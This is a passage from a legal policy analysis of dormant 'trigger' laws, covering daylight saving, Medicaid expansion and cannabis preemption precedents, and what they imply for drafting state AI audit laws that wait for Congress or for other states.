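The list of sponsors on the U.S. Senate's *Sunshine Protection Act of 2025* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Ten of the sixteen senators listed represent states that LeClercq counts, although those states hold only 36 of the 100 Senate seats. Cotton and Rounds represent states outside that group.

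But a senator and a state legislature may both support permanent daylight saving time because the same voters dislike changing their clocks. Representative Vern Buchanan of Florida has introduced the House bill in every Congress since 2018, according to the Washington Examiner's *House approves permanent daylight saving time*, so the federal campaign began about when the state laws did. The Senate also passed its bill by unanimous consent in 2022, so there is no record of which senators the state laws had persuaded, if any.

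The 2026 House vote is a better test. LeClercq suggested that the House had held back because too few states had acted, and that it might change its position as more did. But the number of states hardly changed before the vote, while the White House began lobbying hard for the bill. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Passes Legislation to Make Daylight Saving Time Permanent* (2026) credited constituents and evidence of economic and safety benefits. The state laws probably helped keep the subject on the agenda, but they do not explain why the House changed its position.

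A state that passes a dormant AI law to pressure Congress should therefore expect modest results. It should also expect Congress to choose its own solution, as the text of the daylight saving bill shows.

### Congress may act in a way the trigger does not cover

Florida's trigger law takes effect if Congress amends 15 U.S.C. 260a to "authorize states" to keep daylight saving time all year. The Senate bill would instead repeal that section and move standard time forward by an hour across the country. Only states that have already opted out of daylight saving time, such as Arizona and Hawaii, could choose, though Scott told Newsradio WFLA Orlando for *Sen. Rick Scott Vows To Get Vote On Sunshine Protection Act* (2026) that the bill lets states decide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Sunshine Protection Act of 2025* (2025), as introduced, contained the same repeal.

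If Congress enacted either text, federal law would put Florida on permanent daylight saving time. Florida's own trigger might never operate, because Congress would have repealed the section instead of amending it and would not have authorized anything. Colorado would get the new time whether or not its neighbors agreed, even though its legislature had made their agreement a condition. An earlier House bill, H.R. 1474, would have made daylight saving time optional, which is much closer to what Florida's drafters intended.

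The mismatch is harmless for Florida because it would get the result it wanted anyway, but a similar mismatch could matter a great deal for an AI law. Suppose a state's audit duty begins when Congress "authorizes states to require audits", and Congress instead repeals an earlier ban on state AI laws without authorizing anything. The state would be free to require audits, but a developer could argue that the trigger event had not occurred. The clause should cover any federal change that allows states to require audits, not only an explicit authorization.

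### Medicaid: the trigger events that did not happen

When a state expands Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health insurance law, the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of covering the people added, and the state pays 10 percent. Some legislatures agreed to expand only with a yielding trigger that would end the new coverage or require a review of it if the federal share fell. *Which states have trigger laws to automatically end Medicaid expansion*, a consumer guide updated in 2026, lists thirteen such states.

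| State | Federal share that sets off the clause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Below 80% | Coverage ends, with no set waiting period |
| Arkansas | Below 90% | The state moves people out within 120 days |
| Illinois | Below 90% | Coverage ends within three months after the month of the cut |
| Indiana, Montana, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio | Below 90% | Coverage ends |
| Utah | Below 90% | Coverage ends the day after the next legislative session |
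| Virginia | Any cut from the funding method of January 1, 2024 | Coverage ends |
| Idaho, Iowa, New Mexico | Below 90% | The state reviews the expansion and may cut or end it |

The 2025 federal budget law, H.R. 1, did not trigger any of these clauses. Early that year, a House committee had listed a lower federal share among possible savings, but the final law kept it at 90 percent. The law cut Medicaid in other ways, including a work requirement and more frequent eligibility checks for people in the expansion group. Because the clauses depended only on the federal share, Congress could make large cuts to Medicaid without triggering them.

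A per-person cap on federal funding would have been a harder case. If covering one person costs $8,000 a year, the federal government pays $7,200 at a 90 percent rate. If Congress capped its payment at $6,750 but left the 90 percent rate in the statute, the real federal share would be about 84 percent (6,750 ÷ 8,000). Illinois's clause refers to the official matching rate, so the state could argue that the cap did not trigger it. Virginia's clause covers a change in method "resulting in a reduction in federal medical assistance", which describes the cap fairly well.

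*How Would Changes to Federal Medicaid Expansion Funding Impact People* (2025), from CCF, a health policy center at Georgetown University, disputed the apparent belief of some House Republican leaders that a cap would definitely not activate the triggers. The dispute is some evidence that members of Congress were considering the triggers. It does not show that the triggers caused Congress to keep the 90 percent rate, even though more than three million people could have lost coverage if Congress had cut it.

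A drafter of a yielding trigger for AI faces the same choice between a number and a description. If a clause suspends state audits while federal law requires "an annual audit," they would stay suspended even if Congress let companies audit themselves. State audits would resume in that case if the clause instead specified "an annual audit by an evaluator independent of the developer."

### States that changed their triggers

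The threat of a federal cut led some states to reconsider laws that had been dormant for years. Utah made the most useful change. Its old clause would have ended coverage no later than the next July 1. Under a 2026 amendment, coverage lasts until the day after the next legislative session, and within sixty days of a cut the state must prepare a plan for possibly keeping the expansion. This would give legislators a chance to decide again using the actual figures.

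A 2025 Idaho law directs the state's health department to offset any extra state cost that arises while the legislature is out of session, for example by paying doctors and hospitals less. Ohio instead added a new trigger in its 2025 budget. South Dakota's legislature put one on the November 2026 ballot, while a similar proposal in Oklahoma failed to pass.

Other proposals stalled. A 2025 Illinois bill to remove the state's trigger was still under consideration in 2026. So was a North Carolina bill to lower that state's threshold to the federal share for ordinary Medicaid, about 65 percent. Virginia's budget omitted an amendment that would have required recommendations for preserving people's access to care.

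Georgetown CCF warns against predicting what states will do from the text of their triggers alone. Legislatures have to balance their budgets, so some might end coverage after a cut too small to meet the statutory threshold, and others might look for ways to keep it. The text of an AI trigger is also not enough to predict what a state will do, because the trigger only determines what happens if the legislature does nothing. That default matters most when lawmakers are out of session or deadlocked.

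### How reciprocal clauses work

A reciprocal clause addresses a state's fear of acting alone. LeClercq explains this with the assurance game, a standard model of cooperation. Two states each choose whether to adopt a new policy. If both adopt it, each gets a payoff of 4. A state that keeps the old policy gets 3 whatever the other does, and a state that adopts the new one alone gets 0.

If a state thinks the other will adopt the policy with probability *p*, adopting it unconditionally is worth 4*p* on average, which beats the safe payoff of 3 only if *p* is above 75 percent. With a reciprocal clause, the state gets 4 if the other joins and 3 if it doesn't, because the law stays dormant. The average is 3 + *p*, which is never worse than keeping the old policy.

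LeClercq nevertheless calls these clauses "extremely risky" because other states may not cooperate. But for a single state, the clause replaces most of that risk with delay. The model also includes no cost for a dormant law, which would be wrong if the federal government withheld grants because of it.

Trigger laws suit small states better than large ones. A developer might withdraw a product from Wyoming to avoid an audit but would be much less willing to leave California. Large states can therefore act alone, as California did, while a small state may want others to join first.

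States have sometimes used reciprocal clauses without getting the policy they wanted. Wyoming's daylight saving law could take effect only if four neighbors, Colorado, Idaho, Montana and Utah, enacted similar laws. NCSL reported in 2023 that all four had done so, but Wyoming still changes its clocks because its law also depends on action by Congress.

Wyoming's clause counted laws that its neighbors had enacted, whether or not those laws had taken effect. This avoided a deadlock in which two states each wait for the other's law to take effect and neither law ever does. Counting enacted laws can still cause disputes when those laws have conditions of their own. Klein (2026), in *Daylight Savings Policy in State Legislatures*, describes Idaho's law as dependent on action by Washington, so someone could question whether it matches Wyoming's.

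### The Compact Clause

Read literally, the Constitution's Compact Clause would require Congress to consent to almost any cooperation between states, but the Supreme Court has read it more narrowly.

In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), companies challenged a compact that Congress had never consented to, under which states had set up a joint commission on taxing businesses that operate in several states. The Court asked whether the compact increased the states' power at the expense of the federal government. It accepted that the member states might gain some bargaining power, but upheld the compact because it did not give them "any powers they could not exercise in its absence".

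The statutes in *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985) were closer to a reciprocal clause. Massachusetts and Connecticut let banking companies from other New England states buy local banks if the buyer's home state offered the same right. The Court doubted that the two statutes amounted to a compact. LeClercq draws four signs of a compact from the opinion, and the table applies them to an AI audit law that would take effect once three other states had passed similar laws.

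| Sign of a compact | Does the AI law have it? | What the drafter can do |
|---|---|---|
| The states create a joint body | No | Have the state's own official count the other laws |
| One state's law depends on action by another | Yes | Nothing, because this is the purpose of the clause |
| A state cannot freely change or repeal its law | No | Say that the legislature may amend or repeal the act at any time |
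| The arrangement limits each state's own rules | Slightly, because only similar laws count | Require a few shared features and let the rest differ |

A reciprocal AI law shows the second sign more clearly than the banking statutes did. Those statutes were already in force and used reciprocity to decide which banks could enter, whereas no part of the AI law would take effect until other legislatures acted. Even if a court found an agreement, a developer would still have to show under *U.S. Steel* that it threatened federal power. That would be difficult, since a state can require audits by itself, as Illinois has done.

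The legal risk from an ordinary reciprocal clause is therefore low. It would rise if the states created a joint office to approve auditors for all of them and promised not to leave for five years. States that want that much integration should ask Congress for consent.

State laws on daylight saving time have usually followed LeClercq's safer design, which also waits for Congress to act. Every state on LeClercq's list that has adopted a reciprocal clause for daylight saving time has also included a federal condition, so these laws do not test a clause that depends on other states alone.

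### Counting states for an AI law

How a reciprocal AI law defines a matching law may determine whether it is ever dormant. If a state passed an audit law in 2027 that took effect only after three other states regulated frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois would already satisfy the condition. If the clause counted only states that require independent audits, only Illinois would count so far.

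Counting states also treats Wyoming and Texas as equal. The National Popular Vote Compact, a plan to elect the president by popular vote, avoids this by taking effect only when its members hold at least 270 electoral votes. An AI law could similarly take effect only when states with 30 percent of the US population have passed similar laws. Population share would be a better guide than the number of states to whether developers faced a shared rule.

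The clause also needs a provision for repeal. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before the act took effect. If another state had counted that act toward its total, it would have been unclear whether the total still stood. A sensible provision would use the total on the day an official certifies it and keep the duties in force if a state later repeals its law, unless the legislature decides otherwise.

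### Does old consent still count?

One objection to dormant laws is that the people who live under them may not agree with the people who passed them. Idaho, Oregon, Utah and Washington already had dormant measures for permanent daylight saving time in 2025, when legislators in all four states were considering permanent standard time, according to Fortune (2025). Those bills show that some legislators disputed the earlier choice, but not that most had changed their minds. In Wyoming, a legislative committee rejected a similar bill from 2023.

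All old statutes raise this problem to some extent. Few of today's voters had a say in the federal law on clock changes, for example, which dates from 1966. But people notice an operating law and can campaign against it, while they have no experience of a dormant law on which to base an opinion.

Experience can change opinions quickly. The United States tried year-round daylight saving time in 1974, during an energy crisis. Parents worried about children walking to school in the dark, public support fell sharply, and Congress ended the experiment that October. Support for AI audits could shift just as much once companies and customers see what the audits cost, or after a serious accident.

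In *Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws*, Wallace-Wolf (2026) makes a more philosophical objection. He argues that a legal system must "show its work" by supporting and displaying the reasoning that lawmakers and other legal actors owe the public, and that trigger laws fail to do this. He defines trigger laws as only those that wait for the Supreme Court to find their own content constitutional. That definition covers the abortion bans, but not Florida's clause or an AI law that waits for Congress.

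An AI law could still fall within his definition. For example, a state might pass a ban on certain chatbot outputs that takes effect the day the Supreme Court holds that such bans do not violate the First Amendment. Even for laws outside that definition, his concern is a good reason for a legislature to record why it wants the duties, what evidence it relied on, and why it chose to wait. A later legislature could then check whether those reasons still hold.

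### Notice and preparation

Dormant laws can also surprise people. A Medicaid patient in Arizona could lose coverage after a vote in Congress, with no new state vote and no set waiting period. To anticipate this, the patient would have to know both the federal matching rate and a condition in the state code. If an AI law took effect this way, a large developer's lawyers would notice, but a start-up or an employee with new whistleblower rights might not.

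Specialists disagree about how many dormant daylight saving laws exist, because some count resolutions or ballot measures. A state could reduce the confusion by publishing a yearly list of its dormant laws, with the trigger event and current status of each. It should also note beside each dormant section of its official code that the section is not yet in effect, so that nobody obeys it too early or overlooks it later.

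Staffing is a separate problem, as the lack of written plans for the abortion bans showed. Utah's sixty-day planning duty is an improvement, but the work starts only after the federal cut. An AI agency would need more than sixty days to hire engineers and choose test methods. The law should require a first plan within a year of enactment and an update every two years, and it should fund a small permanent staff.

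### Repeal, review dates and sunsets

The simplest reply to the consent objection is that a legislature can repeal a dormant law whenever it likes. Lawmakers do sometimes revisit their triggers, as Utah's amendment shows. But repeal requires a majority in both houses and usually the governor's agreement, so an old trigger can easily survive without anyone voting to keep it, as the stalled bills in Illinois and North Carolina show.

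A review date, like the annual one in California's SB 53, is a mild remedy because the legislature can ignore the resulting report. For a dormant law, the review should also cover whether the trigger event still makes sense and how ready the state is.

A sunset clause forces a decision by ending a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. But a state that uses a dormant law to press Congress would lose some leverage each time renewal was in doubt. With a five-year sunset, Florida's 2018 act would have expired in 2023, three years before the House passed a federal bill, unless lawmakers renewed it.

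How long an untriggered clause lasts before it expires should depend on the trigger event. A clause based on AI capability should probably expire after about four years, because the tests and definitions it relies on will soon be outdated. A clause triggered by congressional action could reasonably last eight years. In a state such as Texas, where the legislature meets every other year, the expiry date should fall shortly after a regular session so that lawmakers can renew the law before it expires.

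The sunset should apply only while the law is dormant. The text could say that the act expires on July 1, 2031, "unless the trigger event has occurred before that date". Without those words, a law triggered in May 2031 could expire during the ninety days companies are given to prepare.

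## Cannabis: what happened when states legislated against federal law

Unlike Florida, which passed its daylight saving act and waited for Congress, states legalized cannabis while federal law still banned it. California allowed medical use in 1996, and Colorado and Washington voted for recreational use in 2012. According to Collins's *Federal Schedule III and State Cannabis Systems Legislative Brief Series*, forty states and the District of Columbia now have medical programs, and twenty-four states and the District allow recreational use. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by Marijuana Moment, a cannabis policy news site, found that no state had reversed its legalization.

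The cannabis record gives only limited support for the idea that a state can pass whatever AI law it likes and outlast federal opposition. Cannabis states removed their own penalties, and Congress cannot order a state to restore them. But Congress can displace the duties that state AI laws put on companies.

### The federal ban in court

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use.

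The main test of the federal ban came from California, where federal agents destroyed six marijuana plants that Diane Monson was growing for her own medical use, as state law allowed. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to unsold marijuana that stayed in California. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), holding that Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that homegrown marijuana affected the national market. The Court found that basis in the difficulty of telling local plants from others, and reasoned that an exemption could leave a "gaping hole" in the federal act.

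*Raich* confirmed that federal agents could enforce federal law in California, but it did not strike down the state's law or restore the state's penalties. According to the findings in Michigan's 2008 medical marijuana act, about 99 of every 100 marijuana arrests were made under state law. Once a state stopped making those arrests, most users had little reason to fear prosecution.

Congress had also limited how far the act displaces state law. Section 903, printed in the U.S. Code's *Application of State law* (2011), ruled out field preemption, the argument that Congress intended federal law to occupy the whole field, which had defeated Arizona's immigrant registration law. The act preempts a state law only if there is a "positive conflict" between them and the two "cannot consistently stand together". Judges still had to decide what counted as a positive conflict.

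Opponents of legalization had trouble getting a federal court to decide whether federal law preempted it. Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court for permission to sue Colorado directly, complaining that marijuana from its licensed market was crossing their borders. In *Nebraska v. Colorado* (2016), the Court refused without explanation and without ruling on preemption. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, questioned whether the Court had any discretion to turn away a dispute between states.

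The two states then tried to join a pair of cases in the federal appeals court that covers Colorado. But only the Supreme Court can hear a dispute between states, so the appeals court had to turn them away as well.

One of those cases, the Tenth Circuit's *Safe Streets Alliance v. Hickenlooper* (2017), involved Michael and Phillis Reilly, whose pasture in Pueblo County was a few feet from a state-licensed grower's building. The Reillys asked the court to cancel every recreational marijuana license in Colorado, and a group of sheriffs and county attorneys from Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska brought a similar suit. The court dismissed these claims because the plaintiffs had not identified a federal right of their own that Colorado had violated. It did not decide whether the licenses conflicted with federal law.

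The Reillys did better against the grower. The Tenth Circuit let them sue under the federal racketeering law, which allows people to claim damages if organized crime harms their property. Growing marijuana was a federal crime even with a state license, and the Reillys had plausibly alleged that the smell and the criminal business next door had reduced their land's value. The court stressed that its decision was narrow. A jury rejected the claim in 2018, but the license had not protected the grower from three years of litigation.

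### Permission and exemption in Oregon and Michigan

State supreme courts ruled on whether federal law preempted state cannabis laws because people raised the question in ordinary disputes over jobs and land, and the courts in Oregon and Michigan reached different answers.

The Oregon Supreme Court's *Emerald Steel Fabricators, Inc. v. BOLI* (2010) concerned a temporary drill press operator who used medical marijuana outside work. He told his supervisor because he would need to pass a drug test to get a permanent job, and the company dismissed him a week later. Oregon law required employers to accommodate disabled workers, but did not protect anyone using illegal drugs. This exclusion did not apply to uses "authorized" by state law, and the state's medical marijuana act provided that a cardholder "may engage in" medical use.

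The court held, with two justices dissenting, that federal law preempted this authorization. It accepted that a person could obey both laws by not using marijuana, but concluded that permitting what Congress had banned was an obstacle to Congress's purpose. By analogy, if Congress barred everyone under 21 from driving, a state could not license sixteen-year-olds to drive. Because the authorization was invalid, the worker's marijuana use was illegal under the employment law, and he lost his case.

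The Oregon Supreme Court left in place the parts of the act that exempted patients from state criminal penalties. It explained that Congress cannot require a state to make something a crime under state law.

John Ter Beek wanted to grow medical marijuana at his home in Wyoming, Michigan. The city had passed a zoning ordinance against any use of land "contrary to federal law". Michigan's medical marijuana act protected registered patients from a "penalty in any manner", but the city argued that federal law preempted that protection.

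In *Ter Beek v. City of Wyoming* (2014), the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously rejected the city's argument. The state's protection did not stop federal agents from enforcing federal law, and nothing in the federal act required Michigan to help them. The city's ordinance was invalid because it punished people whom state law protected. It is also a small example of dynamic incorporation, since it banned any use of private land that Congress might prohibit.

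The two decisions are compatible, because Oregon's concerned a permission and Michigan's an exemption. But the Michigan Supreme Court also doubted the Oregon court's reasoning. The Oregon court had relied on *Michigan Canners*, a 1984 US Supreme Court case about farmers, which it read as a case of a state permitting what federal law prohibited. The Michigan court pointed out that the state law in that case went further, by forcing farmers to accept terms negotiated by an association when federal law gave them a choice. The Michigan court's reading seems better, and the Oregon court retreated in 2011, when it wrote that *Emerald Steel* had not created a general rule against state laws that authorize what federal law prohibits.

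A drafter can avoid the dispute by wording an exemption carefully. Suppose Congress banned AI systems from prescribing drugs without a doctor, and a state wanted to allow it. Courts might strike down a clause that "authorizes" the practice, but they would probably uphold one that removes the state's own penalties. Neither clause would protect a company from federal enforcement.

### Federal restraint: memoranda and the spending rider

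Federal prosecutors could have charged any state-licensed seller, so the industry's safety depended largely on Justice Department policy. In 2009 the department advised prosecutors not to focus on patients who clearly complied with state medical marijuana laws. It issued a broader memorandum after the votes in Colorado and Washington.

Deputy Attorney General James Cole's memorandum *Guidance Regarding Marijuana Enforcement* (2013) listed eight federal priorities, including keeping marijuana away from minors, keeping profits away from cartels, and preventing shipments to states where it was illegal. According to the memorandum, a business that followed the rules in a state with "strong and effective" regulation was less likely to threaten these priorities, so state enforcement would remain the main way of dealing with marijuana there.

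The memorandum created no legal rights. Cole wrote that neither the guidance nor a state law was a defense to a federal charge. He also reserved the option to challenge a state's regulatory system in court, though the department never sued to overturn a state's legalization.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the guidance in January 2018. The Justice Department called this "a return to the rule of law" and told each US attorney to choose cases under ordinary principles. According to Vanderbilt University's *Jeff Sessions Rescinds Obama-Era Enforcement Guidance*, the US attorney in Colorado announced that his office would keep its existing approach. The federal government did not dismantle the state systems, but a licensed shop in Denver had no right to that restraint and could not have sued if prosecutors had changed their minds.

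The medical programs have had firmer protection since December 2014, when Congress added a rider, or extra condition, to the Justice Department's annual funding. The rider bars the department from using the money to prevent states from "implementing their own laws" on medical marijuana. Congress has passed it in every budget cycle since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*.

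The department argued that it could still prosecute individuals, because a prosecution leaves the state's law in place. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), which combined ten cases from California and Washington. The court held that punishing people for conduct the state permits prevents the state from giving its law practical effect. Defendants could therefore ask a judge to stop a prosecution, but had to show that they had strictly complied with state law.

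In 2022 the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, declined to require strict compliance. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts still differ on what conduct the rider protects. The rider does not cover recreational marijuana.

The Ninth Circuit also warned that the rider only withholds money, and the Congressional Research Service writes that the rider "does not remove criminal liability". Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so someone who sold medical marijuana in 2026 could face prosecution in 2029 if Congress had dropped the rider by then.

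Congress can also change the rider's terms each time it renews it. In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a spending bill with an updated rider and a separate provision to block the wider federal rescheduling of marijuana, Marijuana Moment reported. Its Senate counterpart proposed continuing the current rider without the rescheduling provision, according to Angell (2026), in *Senate Panel Proposes Extending State Medical Marijuana Protections, Without House's Anti-Rescheduling Provision*.

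The table separates the protections that rested on law from those that rested on discretion.

| Protection | Basis | What it covers | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of state penalties | Law: the anti-commandeering rule | Arrest and punishment by the state | The state |
| Section 903 | Law: a permanent federal statute | State laws that do not positively conflict with the federal act | Congress |
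| Spending rider | Law: an annual federal statute | Federal prosecution over state-legal medical marijuana | Congress, by not renewing it |
| 2013 memorandum | Discretion | Medical and recreational businesses in well-regulated states | The Justice Department, which withdrew it in 2018 |
| Restraint since 2018 | Discretion | Whatever each US attorney decides | Each US attorney or the attorney general |

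Recreational sellers have had only discretion to protect them from federal prosecution.

### What federal illegality cost the industry

Cannabis businesses that avoided prosecution still paid higher taxes because their sales were illegal under federal law. Section 280E of the federal tax code denies deductions to any business that sells Schedule I or II drugs illegally. Congress added the section in 1982 after a court let a drug dealer deduct his business expenses. A shop can subtract what it paid for its stock, but not what it spends on rent, advertising or sales staff.

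The table compares two imaginary shops with identical accounts.

| | Ordinary shop | Cannabis shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of stock | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Rent, wages and other expenses | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Profit before tax | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Taxable income | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Federal tax at 21% | $21,000 | $84,000 |
| Profit after tax | $79,000 | $16,000 |

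If the cannabis shop's expenses rose by $20,000, its tax bill would exceed its profit. Many businesses apparently did not pay in full. A 2020 audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration estimated that cannabis businesses in California, Oregon and Washington owed about $48 million more for 2016 than the government had assessed. The Rockefeller Institute's *The Realities of Rescheduling Medical Cannabis* explains that an April 2026 federal order moved state-regulated medical products to Schedule III, which section 280E does not cover, but excluded recreational programs.

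Banks were wary of marijuana businesses because money from marijuana sales is the proceeds of a federal crime. In written questions to Cole in 2013, senators described the industry as largely cash-based and asked what guidance federal drug agents had received about its use of armored cars and banks. The Treasury and the Justice Department issued guidance in 2014 to reassure banks. Sessions withdrew the Justice Department's part in 2018, and Good Morning America quoted a department official as saying that "certain bank activities involving marijuana are contrary to federal law".

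The Treasury's guidance stayed in place, and some banks continued to serve cannabis businesses. In early 2019 the Treasury counted just over 600 banks and credit unions that had reported serving them, out of more than 10,000 in the country. These institutions had to file regular reports on their cannabis customers.

Federal law also prevents licensed growers from selling across state lines, even between two states that have legalized marijuana. Each state therefore has its own closed market. Oregon's liquor commission, which regulates recreational marijuana there, found in 2019 that growers were producing about twice as much as the state's consumers were buying. Growers could not legally send the surplus to California or anywhere else.

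These harms show that a business can be legal under state law and still not be treated like an ordinary business. A state AI law would not usually expose companies to this kind of harm, because publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor does not break federal law.

### Permitting conduct and restricting it

Colorado's legalization worked mainly because the state stopped punishing people. Congress could not order the state to resume punishing them, under the rule the Supreme Court restated in *Murphy*. If a court had struck down every marijuana license in Colorado, possession would still have been legal under state law, but the state would have lost its system for testing and taxing the drug. Even a federal administration that opposed legalization therefore had a reason to leave the licenses alone.

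California's SB 53 gives the state no such fallback. The law has an effect only if the state can make a developer publish its framework, report an incident or pay a penalty. If Congress validly preempted those duties, a developer could ignore them, and a court would stop the attorney general from collecting the penalty.

States that legalized cannabis also impose duties, such as product testing, labeling and tracking plants from seed to sale. In theory, federal law threatened those rules more than it threatened the repeal of state penalties. The rules lasted partly because they came with a license to sell a product the state had banned, so the companies that had to follow them wanted the system to survive. An AI developer gets nothing comparable from an audit law, since it can already sell its models.

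The cannabis precedent fits an AI law that relaxes a state's own rules. For example, if a state exempted an AI tutoring company from its teacher-licensing law, Congress could not order the state to enforce that law against the company. But most laws that drafters are considering for frontier AI restrict developers, so those laws need a different defense.

A clause like section 903 in a federal AI statute would rule out field preemption and make a state audit requirement easier to defend when the developer could also comply with federal law. But it would protect states less than it appears to, because the Oregon and Michigan courts both interpreted "positive conflict" to include obstacle preemption. States lobbying for a similar clause should ask Congress to limit preemption to cases where a company cannot obey both laws.

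### Services that cross state lines

Marijuana can be grown, sold and used within one state, which gave Raich and Monson a serious constitutional argument, though they lost. An AI developer may train a model in Texas, run it on computers in Virginia and sell access in all fifty states, so it has no equivalent argument, and Congress's power to regulate it under the Commerce Clause is hardly in doubt.

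The closed cannabis markets also limited how much one state's choice affected others. Nebraska complained about marijuana smuggled from Colorado, but Colorado's rules did not change what a shop in another state could sell. An AI developer, however, usually offers the same model nationwide, so if Illinois's auditors found a security weakness, the developer would probably fix it for everyone. That may benefit people elsewhere, but it gives companies and legislators in other states a stronger reason to ask Congress to step in.

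Companies may also argue that a state is regulating business outside its borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, but the ban applied equally to California's own farmers. A state AI law will be easier to defend if it applies to models offered in the state and treats local and outside developers alike.

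### Who can sue

Neighbors, sheriffs and other states tried hardest to overturn Colorado's marijuana law, but the federal courts rejected all their challenges without ruling on preemption. Licensed sellers were better placed to challenge the rules they had to follow, but they had little reason to, because winning could have ended the system that protected them from state prosecution.

An AI developer has a reason to challenge a state AI law, because the law regulates it directly, and a means of doing so, because a federal court can order state officials not to enforce a law that federal law preempts. The developer can also wait until the state seeks a penalty and then raise preemption as a defense. The Tenth Circuit noted that such defenses exist but did not apply to the Reillys, since Colorado was not forcing them to grow marijuana. A state that required a developer to hire an auditor would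 be imposing the kind of compulsion that was missing in their case.

xAI has already sued over laws in Colorado and Minnesota, both times before the law took effect. An AI statute is therefore likely to get an early answer in court, whereas Colorado's marijuana licenses never got a clear federal ruling. Drafters cannot count on years of legal uncertainty to let an industry grow used to the law.

The federal government has also treated the cannabis and AI cases differently. The Obama administration advised the Supreme Court not to hear Nebraska and Oklahoma's case, but in 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's side in Colorado. A later administration could withdraw from such a case, but the company could continue on its own.

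### What carries over to AI

State laws can survive federal opposition that is policy rather than law. State cannabis programs continued after the federal government withdrew the 2013 memorandum, and state AI laws could also survive the December 2025 executive order, because neither document changed what a state may lawfully enact.

Enforcement policy is a poor trigger event because an attorney general can change it by signing a new memorandum. Suppose a state's AI duties had depended on a Justice Department memorandum promising not to challenge them. If that memorandum had lasted as long as the Cole memorandum, the duties would have lapsed after four years and four months. A company could not reasonably plan an audit program around that. A trigger tied to a permanent federal statute would change much less often.

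Congress could also use a spending rider to protect state AI laws. Marijuana Moment quotes the Congressional Research Service's view that Congress can "dictate how the agency may use appropriated funds". A rider could stop the Justice Department's AI task force from spending money on lawsuits against states. It would protect an AI law less well than it protects medical marijuana, because companies could still sue at their own expense. The main threat in cannabis cases was federal prosecution, which only the government can bring.

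Congress could also use a rider against the states, by attaching conditions to grants or funding federal lawsuits. A state that wants a rider to trigger its law should specify what happens if the rider lapses during a budget dispute. A grace period of perhaps six months would keep the law's duties from stopping and restarting each time Congress missed a deadline.

The reliance that legal cannabis created is harder to reproduce with AI laws. If the federal government had closed the shops, it would have wiped out businesses, jobs and tax revenue. Colorado alone had collected more than $2 billion in marijuana taxes and fees by the end of 2022. Members of Congress from states with legal cannabis had constituents to protect, including patients, which probably helped the rider survive under both parties.

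An AI audit law would create a smaller group with a stake in keeping it than cannabis legalization did: auditors, the agency's staff, and companies that had already paid to comply and did not want competitors to avoid the cost. Developers might also come to prefer a familiar state rule to an unknown federal one. But many developers would still save money if Congress ended the audit requirement, while cannabis sellers had no such reason to want their licenses ended.

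A dormant law creates almost none of this reliance, because nobody has built a business or a compliance program around it. A state that expects a fight with Congress over preemption could put a modest reporting duty into force now and require the more expensive audits only after a trigger is met. By the time Congress debated preemption, the state would have several years of incident reports to show what the country would lose if the law were preempted.

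## Cannabis laws written to follow federal change

Most state cannabis laws took effect while federal law still banned the drug, but a few take effect only with federal permission. Oregon, California and Washington have passed trigger clauses for cannabis trade across state lines. Many states follow the federal drug schedules, so a decision by a federal agency can change state law without a new vote. A federal order in April 2026 and a narrower federal definition of hemp have tested both kinds of law.

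### Three laws on interstate trade

The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 582* (2019) allows licensed businesses to trade marijuana with businesses in another state under an agreement between the two states. This provision becomes operative when federal law changes to allow such transfers between authorized businesses or when the US Justice Department issues an opinion or memorandum "allowing or tolerating" them, whichever comes first. The Washington Legislature's *Senate Bill 5069* (2023) uses the same two events and lists its effective date as "Contingent".

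California's *Senate Bill No. 1326* (2022) used a different design. The act itself took effect without a federal trigger, but under *Business and Professions Code section 26308*, an agreement with another state "shall not take effect unless" one of four events occurs.

| | Oregon | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law changes to allow interstate transfers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justice Department opinion or memorandum allows or tolerates them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
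| Federal law bars spending federal money to prevent them | No | No | Yes |
| State attorney general finds no significant legal risk | No | No | Yes |
| What waits for the event | The section allowing trade | The whole act | Each agreement |

California's governor can negotiate an agreement before a triggering event occurs. Washington's entire act takes effect only after such an event, so it gives the governor no authority to sign an agreement beforehand.

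Oregon's liquor commission must notify legislative committees when an event triggers the state's law. *SB 5069* (2023), a Washington Legislature report on the bill, describes a similar duty for that state's cannabis board. Each law takes effect on the date of the event, whether or not the agency has noticed it. The notice is not a certification and would not settle a dispute about whether the event had happened.

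"Tolerating" is the riskiest word in all three laws because the Justice Department can withdraw a memorandum, as it did in 2018. Oregon's clause sets a starting date but no end date. If the department withdrew a memorandum after two years, Oregon's law would stay operative, and growers might take it as permission to keep shipping. California's spending trigger leaves a similar gap if Congress does not renew the spending ban.

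### The California attorney general's opinion

The last event on California's list is one the state can bring about itself, a written opinion from its attorney general that authorizing the trade "will not result in significant legal risk" for the state under federal drug law. The California Department of Cannabis Control requested such an opinion and supplied a legal analysis supporting it.

The attorney general's office disagreed. In *Opinion No. 23-103*, Bonta and Kentfield (2023) concluded on December 19 that authorizing interstate cannabis trade could bring significant legal risk. *California Attorney General Issues Legal Opinion on Interstate Cannabis Commerce*, a summary by the lawyer Omar Figueroa, explains that no agreement can take effect without a change in federal law or policy.

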